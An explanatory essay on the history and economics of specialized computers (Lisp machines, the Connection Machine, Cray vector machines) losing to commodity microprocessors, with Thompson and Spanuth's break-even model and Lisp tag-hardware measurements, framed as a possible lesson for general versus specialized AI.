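# How commodity microprocessors overtook specialized computers, and what that suggests about general and specialized AI

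## Specialized and general-purpose computers before 1990

A specialized computer is one whose hardware runs one class of program faster or more cheaply than a general design would. In the 1980s several companies sold such machines: Lisp machines for artificial intelligence, the Connection Machine for problems that thousands of small processors can share, and vector supercomputers for numerical science. These machines eventually competed with computers built from general-purpose microprocessors, which are single-chip processors that run any program reasonably well and are sold for many uses. Within about fifteen years, the microprocessor-based computers had taken most of the specialized makers' customers. AI developers now face a similar choice between one broad model for many tasks and separate models for separate fields. The earlier episode is a natural place to look for guidance, though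 the similarity may be only partial.

### What a processor does, and why a fitted one is faster

A processor repeatedly fetches an instruction from memory, decodes it, fetches the numbers it refers to, operates on them and stores the result. A program is a list of such instructions. The earliest electronic machines did not store their programs in memory. The operators of ENIAC (1946) used it mainly to compute artillery range tables, and they had to rewire it by hand for even a slightly different calculation (Thompson and Spanuth, 2018, *The Decline of Computers as a General Purpose Technology*). John von Neumann's 1945 design put the instructions in memory, so operators could change tasks by loading another program instead of rewiring the machine.

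A general-purpose chip is slower at a task than a chip designed for it, partly because chip area is limited. A designer can use the area for more arithmetic units, which do many calculations in parallel, or for cache, a small, fast memory close to the processor. Software that sharpens photographs benefits more from arithmetic units because it repeats the same calculation on millions of pixels, while software that reads scattered parts of a large database benefits more from cache. A general-purpose chip has to run both, so its designer chooses a mixture that isn't ideal for either.

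Data movement matters at least as much. A processor sits idle while it waits for data, and Thompson and Spanuth note that it could do millions of calculations in the time it takes to fetch a number from a hard drive. A designer who knows in advance the order in which a program will need its data can lay out the path from memory to match. Specialization also helps with heat, which usually limits how fast a processor can run. Circuits that a task never uses take up room and can waste power, so a chip without them can devote more of its area and power to useful work. The most specialized chips have a single task wired into them. They are fast and use little power, but nobody can add a function to them after they leave the factory.

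### Intel's 4004

The first commercial single-chip processor came out of a contract for calculator parts. In April 1969 Intel agreed to develop a chip set for a Japanese firm that sold calculators under the name Busicom. Intel had opened the previous September to make memory chips and needed income until they were ready. Busicom's own plan was already programmable, according to *history of 4004*, by Faggin, Hoff and colleagues, who were the engineers on both sides, although the usual account is that Busicom asked for a calculator-only chip and Intel proposed a general-purpose one. The plan called for seven different chips, one of them a read-only memory holding "macroinstructions", elaborate commands suited to calculators, so that the same set could serve several calculator models as well as billing machines and cash registers.

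Marcian Hoff, whom Intel had assigned only as a liaison, thought Busicom's plan was too complicated. The chips needed many connections and therefore large, expensive packages, and Intel had few people who could design them. Over July and August 1969 he worked out an alternative. A small general-purpose processor would execute only simple instructions, and short programs would combine these to replace Busicom's complex ones. The processor would handle four bits at a time, enough for one decimal digit.

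Busicom's engineers objected that some calculator functions would now take up too much program memory, and that the processor could not keep in step with outside events such as the movement of a printer. Stanley Mazor, who joined Intel that September, addressed the memory problem with a 20-byte program that read Busicom-style macroinstructions and carried out each one as a series of simple steps. This let the general-purpose chip imitate the specialized one in software. Masatoshi Shima of Busicom refined the program and proposed an instruction that tested an external signal, so the processor could keep in step with outside events. Busicom's managers chose the Intel design in October.

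The imitation was slow. To fit a cheap package with 16 leads, the processor had only four data lines, so it needed five clock cycles to send out an address and read back an instruction, and three more to execute it. At the planned rate of a million cycles a second, each instruction took 8 microseconds, and adding one decimal digit took 80 microseconds. This was fast enough for a desk calculator, and about the speed of an IBM 1620 that Hoff had used in the early 1960s.

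Federico Faggin, who joined Intel in April 1970, had turned the design into a working chip by January 1971. It had about 2,300 transistors and measured 3 by 4 millimetres. Busicom at first held exclusive rights. Intel's management thought the chip suited little besides calculators, so Faggin built a production tester around a 4004 to persuade them otherwise. In May 1971 Intel lowered its prices to Busicom in return for the right to sell the chip to everyone except makers of desktop calculators. Intel dates the chip's public launch to an advertisement of 15 November 1971 and describes it as a "building block" that engineers could buy and adapt with software. Hoff and Mazor worried that customers used to minicomputers would find it too weak. The designers expected it to go mostly into control devices and were not trying to compete with supercomputers.

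### Some terms

*Scalar code* works on one number at a time. To add two rows of 640 temperatures, a scalar program runs a loop 640 times. Each pass fetches two numbers, adds them, stores the sum and checks whether the loop has finished. *Vector code* applies one instruction to a row of numbers. The Cray-1, the best-known vector machine, had registers (storage slots inside the processor) that held 64 numbers each, so the same job took ten passes.

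In a *SIMD* (single instruction, multiple data) computer, many processors execute the same instruction at the same time, each on its own piece of the data. Suppose 65,536 processors each hold one dot of a picture 256 dots wide and 256 high. A single instruction to compare each dot with the one on its left finds every vertical edge at once. But if the next step applies only to dots in shadow, the processors that hold bright dots have to wait.

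All of these depend on *memory bandwidth*, the amount of data a processor can move to and from memory per second. Each addition in the temperature example reads two numbers and writes one. At eight bytes per number, a machine that does 100 million additions per second must move 2.4 billion bytes per second. If its memory can move only half that much, half of its arithmetic capacity goes unused.

*RISC* stands for reduced instruction set computer. An older style of processor might offer a single instruction that fetches two numbers from memory, adds them and puts the result back. A RISC processor does this in four simple instructions (two loads, an add and a store) and relies on the compiler, the program that translates a programmer's text into instructions, to arrange them well. Because the instructions are simple and take similar amounts of time, the processor can easily overlap them, starting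 one before it has finished the last. Strohmaier, Dongarra and colleagues (1999) point out in *The marketplace of high-performance computing* that the Cray-1, an earlier and more expensive machine, already separated memory access from arithmetic in this way.

A chip's *fixed cost* is what its maker spends on design before selling any. If the design costs $10 million, the maker has to recover $10,000 per chip if it sells a thousand, and $10 per chip if it sells a million. A part sold by the million to many different buyers is a *commodity part*.

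*Moore's law*, named after Intel's co-founder Gordon Moore, is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. Intel's 4004 had 2,300 transistors in 1971. Nine doublings over eighteen years give about 1.2 million, which is roughly what Intel's 80486 had in 1989. People often state the law as a doubling of performance at constant cost. Thompson and Spanuth cite an estimate that processor performance grew about 400,000-fold from 1971 to 2016, which is a doubling about every 2.4 years.

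More transistors do not by themselves make a faster chip. For that the industry also needed *Dennard scaling*, which Robert Dennard and his colleagues at IBM set out in 1974. The heat from a switching transistor grows with its capacitance $C$ (the charge it stores per volt), the square of its voltage $V$ and its switching frequency $f$:

$$P \propto C V^2 f$$

When a transistor's dimensions and voltage all shrink to 0.7 of their old values, its capacitance falls to 0.7, the square of its voltage falls to 0.49, and it can switch about 1.4 times as often. Its power is proportional to the product of these three, so it falls to 0.7 × 0.49 × 1.4, or about 0.49, of its old value. The transistor's area also falls to 0.49, so each square millimetre gives off as much heat as before while the chip runs 40% faster. This scaling rule held until about 2005.

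### Three families of machine

Lisp is a programming language for handling lists of symbols, and AI researchers in the 1970s wrote most of their programs in it. They generally ran them on a PDP-10, a large shared computer from the Digital Equipment Corporation, where big interactive programs competed for memory. In 1977 a group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology proposed to give each user a separate processor. In *LISP Machine Progress Report*, Bawden, Greenblatt and colleagues (1977) guessed that a commercial version would cost about $80,000, which was close to the actual prices. *Symbolics, Inc*, a history of the leading manufacturer by Graylin, Kjolaas and colleagues, puts the price of a machine at around $100,000, and a press caption in the Computer History Museum's *Symbolics 3650* record lists a mid-range model at $65,900 in July 1986. Besides AI, Symbolics listed computer-aided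 design, financial analysis and signal processing among the typical uses. Many of the buyers were researchers with money from the Strategic Defense Initiative, the American missile-defence programme, according to Russell Noftsker, the company's first chief executive. One trade editor counted some 7,000 Lisp machines installed worldwide in 1988 and wondered whether there were that many experienced Lisp programmers.

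Danny Hillis of MIT designed the Connection Machine and co-founded Thinking Machines Corporation in 1982 to build it. The first model had a SIMD design with up to 65,536 very simple processors, each handling one bit at a time. According to the Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing's *Connection Machine* entry, the machine was originally built for AI and set records in numerical work after the second model added floating-point hardware, which does arithmetic on numbers with decimal fractions. The Computer History Museum's *The Connection Machine* lists fluid dynamics and stock trading among its other applications but calls the first model "useful only for certain problems". In its early years, the company relied heavily on funding from the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), the US military's research funder. Inc. Technology's *The Rise and Fall of Thinking Machines* (1995) says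 this support left the company with no need to make good business decisions.

Vector supercomputers were the most expensive of the three and had the most established customers. The National Center for Atmospheric Research in Colorado paid $8.86 million for its Cray-1A in 1977, including disks, and used it to model climate and severe storms. NCAR's *CRI Cray-1A S/N 3* page estimates that it did about 4.5 times as much work as the machine already there. Early demand in the United States was led by government laboratories and classified sites, where raw speed mattered most. Universities followed, then car makers and oil companies later in the 1980s. Few vector computers were sold by the standards of the chip industry. Strohmaier and colleagues report 65 sales of the Cray-1 over its production life, and 187 vector computers of all makes installed worldwide in 1986.

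### What "specialized" means here

In *CADR*, Knight, Moon and colleagues (1979) describe the second MIT Lisp processor as a "general-purpose" design and say they deliberately avoided features "that are extremely special purpose". Nothing critical to Lisp was wired in. The processor suited Lisp mostly because of its microcode, a layer of small replaceable programs inside the processor that define what each instruction does. A few hardware shortcuts also helped, though the team admitted these might be useless for anything else. Bawden and colleagues had called the first version "a very unspecialized machine" and counted that as an advantage, since it made the processor faster, cheaper and easier to debug.

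Those memos describe laboratory prototypes, and the commercial machines were more specialized for Lisp. Graylin and colleagues write that the instructions and microcode in Symbolics's processors together "effectively implement Lisp in hardware". The machines could also run Fortran, the standard language of scientific computing, but they had no particular advantage at it and cost perhaps five times as much as a DEC computer. Noftsker conceded that a well-written database ran faster on DEC's VAX.

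The Cray-1 was more general still. It was the fastest machine of its day at both scalar and vector processing, and Cray later supplied a standard Unix operating system. The Connection Machine also ran whatever program its owner wrote, but it comes closest to the popular picture of a specialized computer because a SIMD design suits only problems in which every processor can usefully do the same thing.

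"Specialized" here means tuned for one class of work but able to do others. A laboratory with a Lisp or Fortran program could nearly always run it on some ordinary computer, though more slowly or less conveniently, so the makers of specialized machines could not rely on work that only their machines could do.

### Timeline, 1976 to 2004

| Date | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 1976 | Cray Research delivers the first Cray-1, to Los Alamos | Strohmaier and colleagues |
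| 1977 | MIT's Lisp Machine Group reports on its prototype | Bawden and colleagues |
| 1981 | Symbolics launches its first Lisp machine | Graylin and colleagues |
| 1982 | Hillis co-founds Thinking Machines | Computer History Museum |
| 1983 | Japanese manufacturers deliver their first vector supercomputers of the new generation | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| 1985 | Thinking Machines demonstrates the CM-1; Intel shows a parallel computer built from its own 80286 microprocessors | Strohmaier and colleagues |
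| 1987 | Thinking Machines begins installing the CM-2 | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| 1988 | Symbolics's product revenue falls to $55.6 million, from $101.6 million in 1986 | Graylin and colleagues |
| 1989 | Control Data, once the market leader, closes its supercomputer business | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| 1990 | Intel introduces a parallel computer based on the i860, a microprocessor with the nickname "Cray on a chip" | Strohmaier and colleagues |
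| 1991 | Thinking Machines adopts Sun's standard SPARC microprocessors in the CM-5 | Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing |
| 1992 | The number of vector computers installed worldwide reaches 530 | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| 1993 | CM-5 systems take the top four places in the first TOP500 ranking of supercomputers | Encyclopedia of Parallel Computing |
| 1993 | Symbolics completes its switch to selling software | Graylin and colleagues |
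| 1994 | Thinking Machines declares bankruptcy | Computer History Museum |
| 1999 | Systems built from parts for the wider commercial market are displacing older designs at the very top of supercomputing | Strohmaier and colleagues |
| 2000–2004 | Chip performance per dollar improves by 48% a year | Thompson and Spanuth |

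## How sales volume and yearly improvement cancel a speed advantage

A company that sells a million chips can spend more on its next design than a company that sells a thousand. If the next chip is better, it suits more uses and sells in larger numbers, and the extra revenue pays for more work on the following design. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg described this cycle in 1992 for what they called general purpose technologies, which many industries can use and which keep improving for decades. Thompson and Spanuth apply it to computers. At first only a few buyers, such as the military and the space programme, had work valuable enough to justify the price. Their purchases funded the development of cheaper and faster machines that other industries could afford, and those industries' purchases funded further improvements. Spending eventually grew so large that Intel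 put $183 billion into research and new factories between 2008 and 2017.

For most products the cycle stops early, because the market fills up or the engineers run out of improvements. Being useful to many people is not enough to keep it going, and Thompson and Spanuth give the electric motor as an example. In 1917 a sewing machine with a built-in motor cost $35, more than a quarter of an average household's monthly income. Hamilton Beach sold a separate "home motor" for $11.50, which owners could attach to a range of hand-worked appliances. This general-purpose product had a potential mass market, but powerful motors stayed expensive and cheap motors stayed weak. No single design became strong enough for a blender and cheap enough for a small fan, so manufacturers put a different motor in each appliance. On this account, processors differed from motors because their performance per dollar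 improved faster. A wide market supplies the money, but the general product wins only if money can buy rapid improvement, as it could in chips because transistors kept shrinking.

Programmers were making a similar argument in October 1989 on Usenet, an early network of discussion groups. In the thread that begins with McCalpin's *ATTACK OF KILLER MICROS* (1989), Eric Raymond wrote that "speed goes where the volume market is". He reasoned that makers of high-volume chips had both the incentive and the development money to get the most performance out of current manufacturing methods. He named two technologies that had already lost to silicon microprocessors: the dedicated Lisp machine and gallium arsenide, a costlier chip material that some designers had hoped would replace silicon in fast processors. In both cases, he thought, commodity chipmakers could spread development costs over so many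 units that it was profitable to pack silicon more densely than anyone had expected. Henry Spencer of the University of Toronto added that results from the "obscure byways" of computing would have to be extremely good to compete with the resources behind high-volume products.

Raymond offered no figures, and his slogan needs one correction, because the fastest microprocessor-based computers of the period did not use the best-selling chips. Michael Slater pointed out in the newsletter *Microprocessor Report* that these computers came from Hewlett-Packard and IBM, which designed their own processors. Both firms could justify an expensive design for a small production run because the profit on a whole computer is far larger than the profit on a chip. The deciding factor is therefore the money available for the next design, which firms usually raise by selling millions of chips but can also raise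 by selling fewer, more profitable machines.

### How long a lead lasts

Suppose a specialized machine is $s$ times as fast as a general-purpose one on the day it goes on sale. It then stands still, while new general-purpose machines get faster at a yearly rate $g$. After $t$ years the lead has shrunk to $s/(1+g)^t$, and it is gone when that expression equals 1. Solving for $t$ gives

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln(1+g)}$$

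General-purpose processors improved by 52% a year from 1985 to 2005, according to John Hennessy and David Patterson, who wrote the standard textbook on processor design. Thompson and Spanuth quote the figure, which comes from SPECint, a widely used set of test programs. At that rate, a twofold speed lead lasts 1.7 years, a tenfold lead 5.5 years and a hundredfold lead 11 years. The duration grows with the logarithm of the lead, so each further factor of ten adds another 5.5 years, however much harder it is to achieve than the one before.

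A specialized computer also loses part of its lead before its first sale, because microprocessors keep improving while it is being designed. Thinking Machines, for instance, had existed for at least two years when it demonstrated its first Connection Machine in 1985. At 52% a year, microprocessors become 3.5 times as fast over a three-year design period. A design that is ten times as fast as the microprocessors available when work begins will be only 2.8 times as fast as those available at launch, and will lose that lead two and a half years later. A design that begins with a threefold lead will be behind before launch. Small firms are especially vulnerable because they have few engineers to produce a processor, a memory system and a compiler, and can rarely afford a second team to begin the successor while the first finishes the current machine.

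Michael Golan, who had just taken a graduate course in parallel computing at Princeton, made this case against parallel machines in McCalpin's thread. He wrote that single processors were getting two to four times faster every few years, and that the builders of parallel computers couldn't keep up. Eugene Brooks of the Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory agreed about small gains, saying that using two processors was not worth the trouble if the software was difficult, because next year's microprocessor would be twice as fast anyway. But he disagreed about machines with hundreds or thousands of processors, where he expected gains of 100 or 1,000 times. The formula supports him on both points, since at his assumed rate of a doubling every year, a twofold lead lasts one year and a thousandfold lead lasts about ten.

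Three of the formula's simplifications matter in practice. The most obvious is that the specialized machine stands still. If its maker brings out improved models at a yearly rate $h$, the lead shrinks only by the difference between the two rates:

$$t = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\left(\frac{1+g}{1+h}\right)}$$

If microprocessors improve by 52% a year and the specialized line by 30%, a tenfold speed lead lasts almost 15 years, compared with 5.5 if the specialized line doesn't improve. If the two rates are equal, the lead never ends. A specialized maker therefore needs to improve only about as fast as the microprocessor industry to survive. But this takes steady funding for new designs, which again depends on sales.

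Another difficulty is that $g$ depends on the program. SPECint mainly tests work with whole numbers, and a chip can improve quickly at that while improving slowly at other work. McCalpin, who ran large scientific programs at Florida State University, doubted that commodity chips would acquire the memory bandwidth that vector code needs. A single vector unit working on 64-bit numbers has to move 24 bytes per clock cycle. Most programs could not use that much bandwidth, so a maker selling to the mass market had a financial reason to leave it out. Revenue from high-volume sales funds the improvements that typical buyers want, so a buyer with unusual needs should expect a lower $g$ and a longer-lasting lead for the specialized machine.

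Finally, the formula leaves out price. A machine that is ten times as fast as its rival and costs five times as much has only a twofold advantage per dollar, which lasts 1.7 years at 52% annual improvement. Brooks made a similar calculation for his own programs, which were mostly scalar. For about $40,000, he could buy a microprocessor-based machine with as much memory as one processor's share of a Cray Y-MP, then Cray's current supercomputer. Even if he threw the machine away after a year, when something faster was on sale, his computing would have cost about $5 an hour, compared with $250 an hour for low-priority time on the Cray. The $5 figure assumes that the machine runs day and night, but even at a tenth of that use, the cost would be $50 an hour.

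### Thompson and Spanuth's model

Brooks's alternative was to buy a series of cheap machines, replacing each as better ones appeared. Thompson and Spanuth turn this into a formal rule for choosing between two chips. Their symbols are listed below, with the values they use for the years when microprocessors were improving fastest.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| $P_s$ | Performance of the specialized chip, which stays constant | varies |
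| $P_u$ | Performance of a general-purpose chip at the start | varies |
| $\lambda$ | Yearly improvement of general-purpose chips, in performance per dollar | 48% |
| $r$ | The same improvement as a continuous growth rate, $\ln(1+\lambda)$ | 0.392 |
| $m$ | Years for which a buyer uses each general-purpose chip | 4 |
| $\kappa$ | Cost of manufacturing one chip of either kind | $50 |
| $TFC$ | Total fixed cost of the specialized chip | $30 million |
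| $N$ | Number of specialized chips made | varies |
| $T$ | Years for which the price of one specialized chip would keep a buyer supplied with general-purpose chips | calculated |

The derivation begins with $T$. Call the price of the specialized chip $\pi_s$ and the price of a general-purpose chip $\pi_u$. For the price of one specialized chip, the buyer could have $\pi_s/\pi_u$ general-purpose chips one after another, each used for $m$ years, so

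$$T = m\,\frac{\pi_s}{\pi_u}$$

Thompson and Spanuth assume that both makers add the same percentage markup to their costs, which means that the markup cancels out. Intel's accounts suggested to them that the fixed cost per general-purpose chip was about the same as the manufacturing cost. A general-purpose chip therefore costs $\kappa + \kappa$, or $100. A specialized chip costs $\kappa$ plus its share of the design bill, $TFC/N$. Substituting these costs for the prices gives

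$$T = m\,\frac{\kappa + TFC/N}{2\kappa} = \frac{m}{2}\left(1 + \frac{TFC}{\kappa N}\right)$$

Next they compare the total amount of computing that the two choices deliver over those $T$ years. The specialized chip runs at a constant speed and delivers $P_s T$. The general-purpose chips start at $P_u$ and improve continuously, so their total is the area under a rising curve. The specialized chip is the better purchase if

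$$P_s T \;\ge\; \int_0^T P_u e^{rt}\,dt \;=\; P_u\,\frac{e^{rT}-1}{r}$$

Dividing both sides by $P_u T$ leaves the speed advantage on its own:

$$\frac{P_s}{P_u} \;\ge\; \frac{e^{rT}-1}{rT}$$

The right-hand side is the average speed of the general-purpose chips over the period, as a multiple of their speed at the start. So the specialized chip has to be faster than the *average* general-purpose chip the buyer could have owned for the same money.

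If a specialized chip sells 167,000 copies, each copy's share of the $30 million design bill is $180. Manufacturing adds $50, for a total of $230 per copy. That is 2.3 times the cost of a general-purpose chip, so $T$ is 2.3 × 4, or 9.2 years. Then $rT$ is 3.6, $e^{3.6}$ is about 36.6, and the right-hand side is (36.6 − 1)/3.6, or 9.9. A specialized chip with sales of 167,000 must therefore be about ten times as fast as a general-purpose chip to be worth buying. The same calculation gives the other two rows below. The last column uses the earlier race formula to show when new general-purpose chips match the specialized chip's speed.

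| Speed advantage | Chips needed to break even | Cost per specialized chip | $T$ | Rivals draw level after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100x | 83,000 | $411 | 16.5 years | 11.7 years |
| 10x | 167,000 | $230 | 9.2 years | 5.9 years |
| 2x | 1,000,000 | $80 | 3.2 years | 1.8 years |

In each row the specialized chip is behind for more than a quarter of the period, and those late years count heavily because general-purpose chips are by then so much faster. In the bottom row, at a million copies, the specialized chip costs $80 against $100 for the general-purpose one, but it still has to be twice as fast to be worth making. Raising the speed advantage from tenfold to a hundredfold only halves the number of chips needed, again because of the logarithm. When general-purpose chips improve more slowly, the thresholds fall steeply, which became important after 2004.

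### The cost of rewriting software

The comparison so far assumes that the buyer's programs run on either chip without changes. In practice, a program usually needs rewriting before it can exploit specialized hardware, and Thompson and Spanuth estimate that this costs $11 per line of code. They start from a programmer's salary of $75,000, add 30% for taxes and benefits, and divide by 1,780 working hours a year to get about $55 an hour. At five finished lines an hour, each line costs about $11. They consider five lines an hour an upper limit, especially for complex programs, and note that fewer programmers have the skills that specialized chips often require, so $11 is more likely to be too low than too high.

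In the model, rewriting software adds to the fixed cost, and the number of chips needed at any given speed advantage rises in proportion to the total fixed cost. Rewriting a 100,000-line program adds about $1 million, which raises the number needed at a tenfold advantage only from 167,000 to about 173,000. Rewriting Microsoft Office, which has about 45 million lines, would add about $500 million and raise the number to nearly three million.

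These figures hold only if all the chip's buyers share one rewritten program. That is reasonable for a commercial package, but many of the programs that ran on supercomputers belonged to a single laboratory. If a hundred laboratories each rewrite their own 100,000-line program, they spend a total of $110 million, several times the cost of designing the chip. They also can't know in advance how much speed they will gain. Brooks reported in McCalpin's thread that his group had painfully rewritten a radiation program to use the vector hardware of a Cray X-MP, and that this could at most double the program's speed.

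Having to rewrite programs discourages customers from switching to specialized machines, but it also discourages those who have switched from going back, which protects established makers for a while. In *Evans and Sutherland quits the superbusiness*, a Usenet post from November 1989, Brooks expected new makers of custom computers to fail in the coming year while the old ones barely survived on the inertia of their existing customers.

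But the cost of moving from one general-purpose machine to another was falling. The Unix operating system ran on many makes of computer, and programmers wrote most of its software in the language C, so a buyer could move a program to a different processor largely by recompiling it. Raymond argued in *RISC as the making of UNIX* in 1988 that such standards led customers to expect hardware to be a commodity, which they could buy by the unit of measured speed. The model assumes that a general-purpose buyer changes chips every four years and spends nothing on software. Buyers with programs in C could come close to that, but those whose programs relied on the peculiarities of one machine, or who had large programs written in one processor's low-level instructions, could not.

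### How far the results hold

The top row of the table unrealistically assumes that a buyer keeps a specialized chip with a hundredfold advantage for 16.5 years, through four generations of general-purpose chips. Few people keep a computer that long, and a sensible owner would replace this one once something faster was on sale for $100. The long period distorts the result because the general-purpose chips deliver most of their computing in the last few years.

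It is easy to see how much difference this makes. Suppose that the buyer replaces either kind of chip after four years and compares the amount of computing per dollar. At 48% a year, general-purpose chips average 2.4 times their starting speed over four years, so the specialized chip has to be 2.4 times as fast *for every multiple of its rival's price*:

$$\frac{P_s}{P_u} \;\ge\; 2.4 \times \frac{\pi_s}{\pi_u}$$

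Break-even is then about 920,000 chips for a twofold advantage, close to the million in the original model. For a tenfold advantage it is about 83,000, half the original figure, and for a hundredfold advantage it is about 7,400, less than a tenth of the original 83,000. The claim that a modest advantage needs an enormous market therefore holds up well, but the original figure for a hundredfold advantage depends almost entirely on the 16.5 years.

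Another objection is that the comparison treats the specialized chip as never improving. Thompson and Spanuth respond in the 2021 version of their paper that when the owner eventually replaces the specialized chip, the new one will also benefit from the latest manufacturing technology, and the buyer will face the same choice again. They attribute the disadvantage to a higher fixed cost per chip, which takes longer to pay off, and not to an assumption that specialized chips improve more slowly. This answer works for periods of three or four years but not really for 16.5 years. It also means that the maker must pay for a new design in each generation. In the four-year calculation, a firm with a tenfold advantage needs to sell about 83,000 chips every four years for as long as it stays in business.

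In the model, a calculation in year nine also counts as much as one today, which is wrong for many buyers. Golan pointed out that it is expensive for an engineer to sit idle for two extra days because a simulation takes three days instead of one. A weather forecast is useless if it arrives after the weather it predicts. Such buyers will pay for a temporary speed advantage even when it looks like a bad bargain in terms of total computing over a decade, which helps explain why government laboratories kept buying the fastest machine available.

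The figures behind the table date from 2000 or later, so its chip counts should not be applied to Symbolics or Cray in the 1980s. The $30 million design cost is a 2018 estimate for a chip made with older manufacturing technology; with the newest, it would have been about $80 million. The $50 is Intel's 2015 production costs divided by the roughly 400 million processors it sold, and the four-year replacement cycle comes from a 2016 remark by Intel's chief executive. Only the 48% comes from the period of rapid improvement, and it covers just the last years of that period, 2000 to 2004. Chips in the 1980s had far fewer transistors and were presumably much cheaper to design. The thresholds are proportional to the fixed cost, so a design cost of $3 million, with everything else unchanged, would reduce all of them to a tenth.

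The model fits those companies poorly for a more basic reason, which is that it concerns a $100 chip and its rival, while they sold whole computers at prices high enough to cover a large design cost. Even a $30 million design cost, spread over the 65 Cray-1s sold, comes to about $460,000 per machine, or 5% of the $8.86 million that the atmospheric research centre in Colorado paid for its own. Slater's point about Hewlett-Packard and IBM applies here too. A supercomputer maker could survive with sales in the dozens as long as customers kept paying millions of dollars for each machine, which they would do only while its lead remained large.

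A buyer does not always have to choose between a specialized chip and a general-purpose one. The Next Platform's *The Era of General Purpose Computers is Ending* notes that Thompson and Spanuth did not consider putting both kinds of circuit on the same chip. Microprocessor makers were already doing something like this in 1989. According to Brooks, the latest designs had floating-point units that worked like an assembly line and could have several memory requests under way at once, both techniques familiar from vector supercomputers. Besides competing with the general rate of improvement, then, a specialized maker risks having its best idea copied. If the idea takes up little enough chip area, mass-market firms can add it to their next product and spread the cost over millions of buyers who may never use it.

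## Lisp machines and the compilers that replaced their hardware

By the mid-1970s, the largest Lisp programs no longer fitted comfortably on the PDP-10. Lisp programs keep nearly everything in lists, which are chains of nodes. Each node holds the address of a list element and the address of the next node. The PDP-10 had 36-bit words and 18-bit addresses, so a node fitted exactly into one word, but a program could refer to only $2^{18}$ words, or 262,144. At four and a half bytes per word, that is about 1.2 megabytes, not the 256 kilobytes that Graylin and colleagues give. Bawden and colleagues wrote that MACSYMA, a program for symbolic algebra, and LUNAR, which answered questions in English about moon rocks, had difficulty running in that space. According to Thomas Knight, who built the CADR, longer addresses would have required two words per node and drastic changes to the Lisp interpreter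 and compiler.

The machine was also crowded. In *Rebuttal to Stallman’s Story About The Formation of Symbolics and LMI*, Dan Weinreb, who later helped found Symbolics, recalls fifteen researchers at MIT's AI laboratory sharing a processor that ran at a million cycles a second and had two megabytes of memory. A program that paused for its user to type could lose its memory to somebody else's program, so highly interactive software ran badly. Knight wanted that kind of software. For example, when a programmer changed one procedure, the computer would list all the others the change might affect.

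He also wanted shorter programs. His example was the factorial function, which multiplies a number by every smaller whole number down to 1. The PDP-10's compiled version took 16 instructions of 36 bits each (576 bits), while the CADR's took 10 instructions of 16 bits each (160 bits). One small function is weak evidence about large programs, but a saving on that scale would leave much more memory free for data.

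### One addition, with and without tag hardware

A Lisp variable can hold a whole number at one moment and a list the next, whereas in most languages of the period programmers declared each variable's type in advance. To evaluate `(+ a b)`, the computer must therefore check the types of `a` and `b` before adding them. Lisp systems record the type in a tag, a few bits attached to each piece of data. The original Lisp machines used 32-bit words, with 4 bits for the tag and 28 for the data.

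On a machine that checks tags in hardware, the addition goes roughly like this:

1. The processor takes the two words from its stack, a fast store where programs leave the numbers they are working on.
2. One circuit adds the data fields as if both were small integers. At the same time, another circuit examines the tags.
3. If both tags mark small integers and the sum fits, the processor attaches an integer tag to the result and continues.
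4. If not, it discards the sum and starts a slower routine, which might add two floating-point numbers or report that `b` is a list.

The program contains a single add instruction for all of this. David Moon (1987), a founder of Symbolics and one of its main designers, emphasized that the checks took no extra time because they ran in parallel with the computation. Programmers therefore got both speed and safety without declaring types.

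An ordinary processor of the period had no circuit for tags, so the compiler had to spell out each step as a separate instruction:

1. Copy `a` and blank out everything except its tag.
2. Compare the tag with the code for a small integer, and jump to the slower routine if they differ.
3. Do the same two things for `b`.
4. Remove both tags and add the numbers.
5. Check that the sum has not grown too large for the data field.
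6. Attach an integer tag to the result.

That comes to around ten instructions for an addition that would take one in C. Many Lisp systems needed more, because they called a general procedure for every addition. Steenkiste and Hennessy's *LISP on a Reduced-Instruction-Set-Processor* reports 59 cycles for a checked addition in one such system, compared with one cycle for an unchecked addition.

### Help with garbage collection

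Lisp programs constantly create new nodes and never explicitly free them. Instead, a garbage collector periodically searches memory for nodes that the program can no longer reach and frees their space. It has to distinguish addresses from numbers that look like addresses, and it uses tags to do so.

The PDP-10 had no instruction to help with garbage collection. Symbolics's processors had several that only a garbage collector would use, and Moon wrote a collector to exploit them. Most collectors of the time made programs pause noticeably. Russell Noftsker, a founder of Symbolics who became its chief executive, said programs ran faster with Moon's collector than with no collection at all. He was describing his own company's product, but garbage collection could take up much of a program's running time. When Steenkiste and Hennessy gave one of their test programs too little memory, it spent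 about half its time collecting garbage.

The owner of an ordinary computer could reduce garbage collection by buying more memory. Ragharan and Galant (1992), in *Analysis of a Benchmark Suite to Evaluate Mixed Numeric and Symbolic Processing*, timed the same Lisp programs on several computers for NASA. On a DEC 8800, a theorem-proving program took 10.75 seconds with the standard memory settings. With a larger allocation, the collector never had to run and the program finished in 4.9 seconds. More memory was enough for a program that stopped after a few seconds, but a programmer who worked in one Lisp session all day would eventually fill any amount of it and could still benefit from a collector without pauses.

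### How much tag hardware could save

Steenkiste and Hennessy worked at Stanford, where Hennessy's group had designed a RISC processor called MIPS-X. MIPS-X was a good test because the group had based its design mainly on measurements of Pascal and C programs and had given it no Lisp features. The chip did not exist yet in 1986, so Steenkiste and Hennessy simulated it. Every instruction took one cycle, so they could time a program accurately by counting instructions and idle cycles. Their eleven test programs included a theorem prover, an inventory system and parts of a Lisp compiler.

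On average, the programs spent 11.4% of their time checking tags. Attaching and removing tags brought the total to about 22%. The Lisp system in the study skipped type checks when it took lists apart, and adding those checks would lengthen the running time by a further 14.6%.

These percentages limit what tag hardware alone can achieve. If it eliminated all the tag work, a program that took 100 seconds would take 78, making it 1.28 times as fast. With the list checks included, the time would fall from 114.6 seconds to 78, making the program 1.47 times as fast. Microprocessors that improve by 52% a year, the rate in the earlier race formula, would match the first speedup in seven months and the second in eleven.

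Some programs would have gained much more than the average. One that manipulated algebraic fractions spent a quarter of its time in general arithmetic procedures, and a small benchmark called Tak ran 6.3 times as fast when Steenkiste and Hennessy replaced checked additions with unchecked ones. But they also suggested that the compiler could address this without special hardware by first testing whether both numbers were small integers, adding them directly if they were, and calling the general procedure otherwise.

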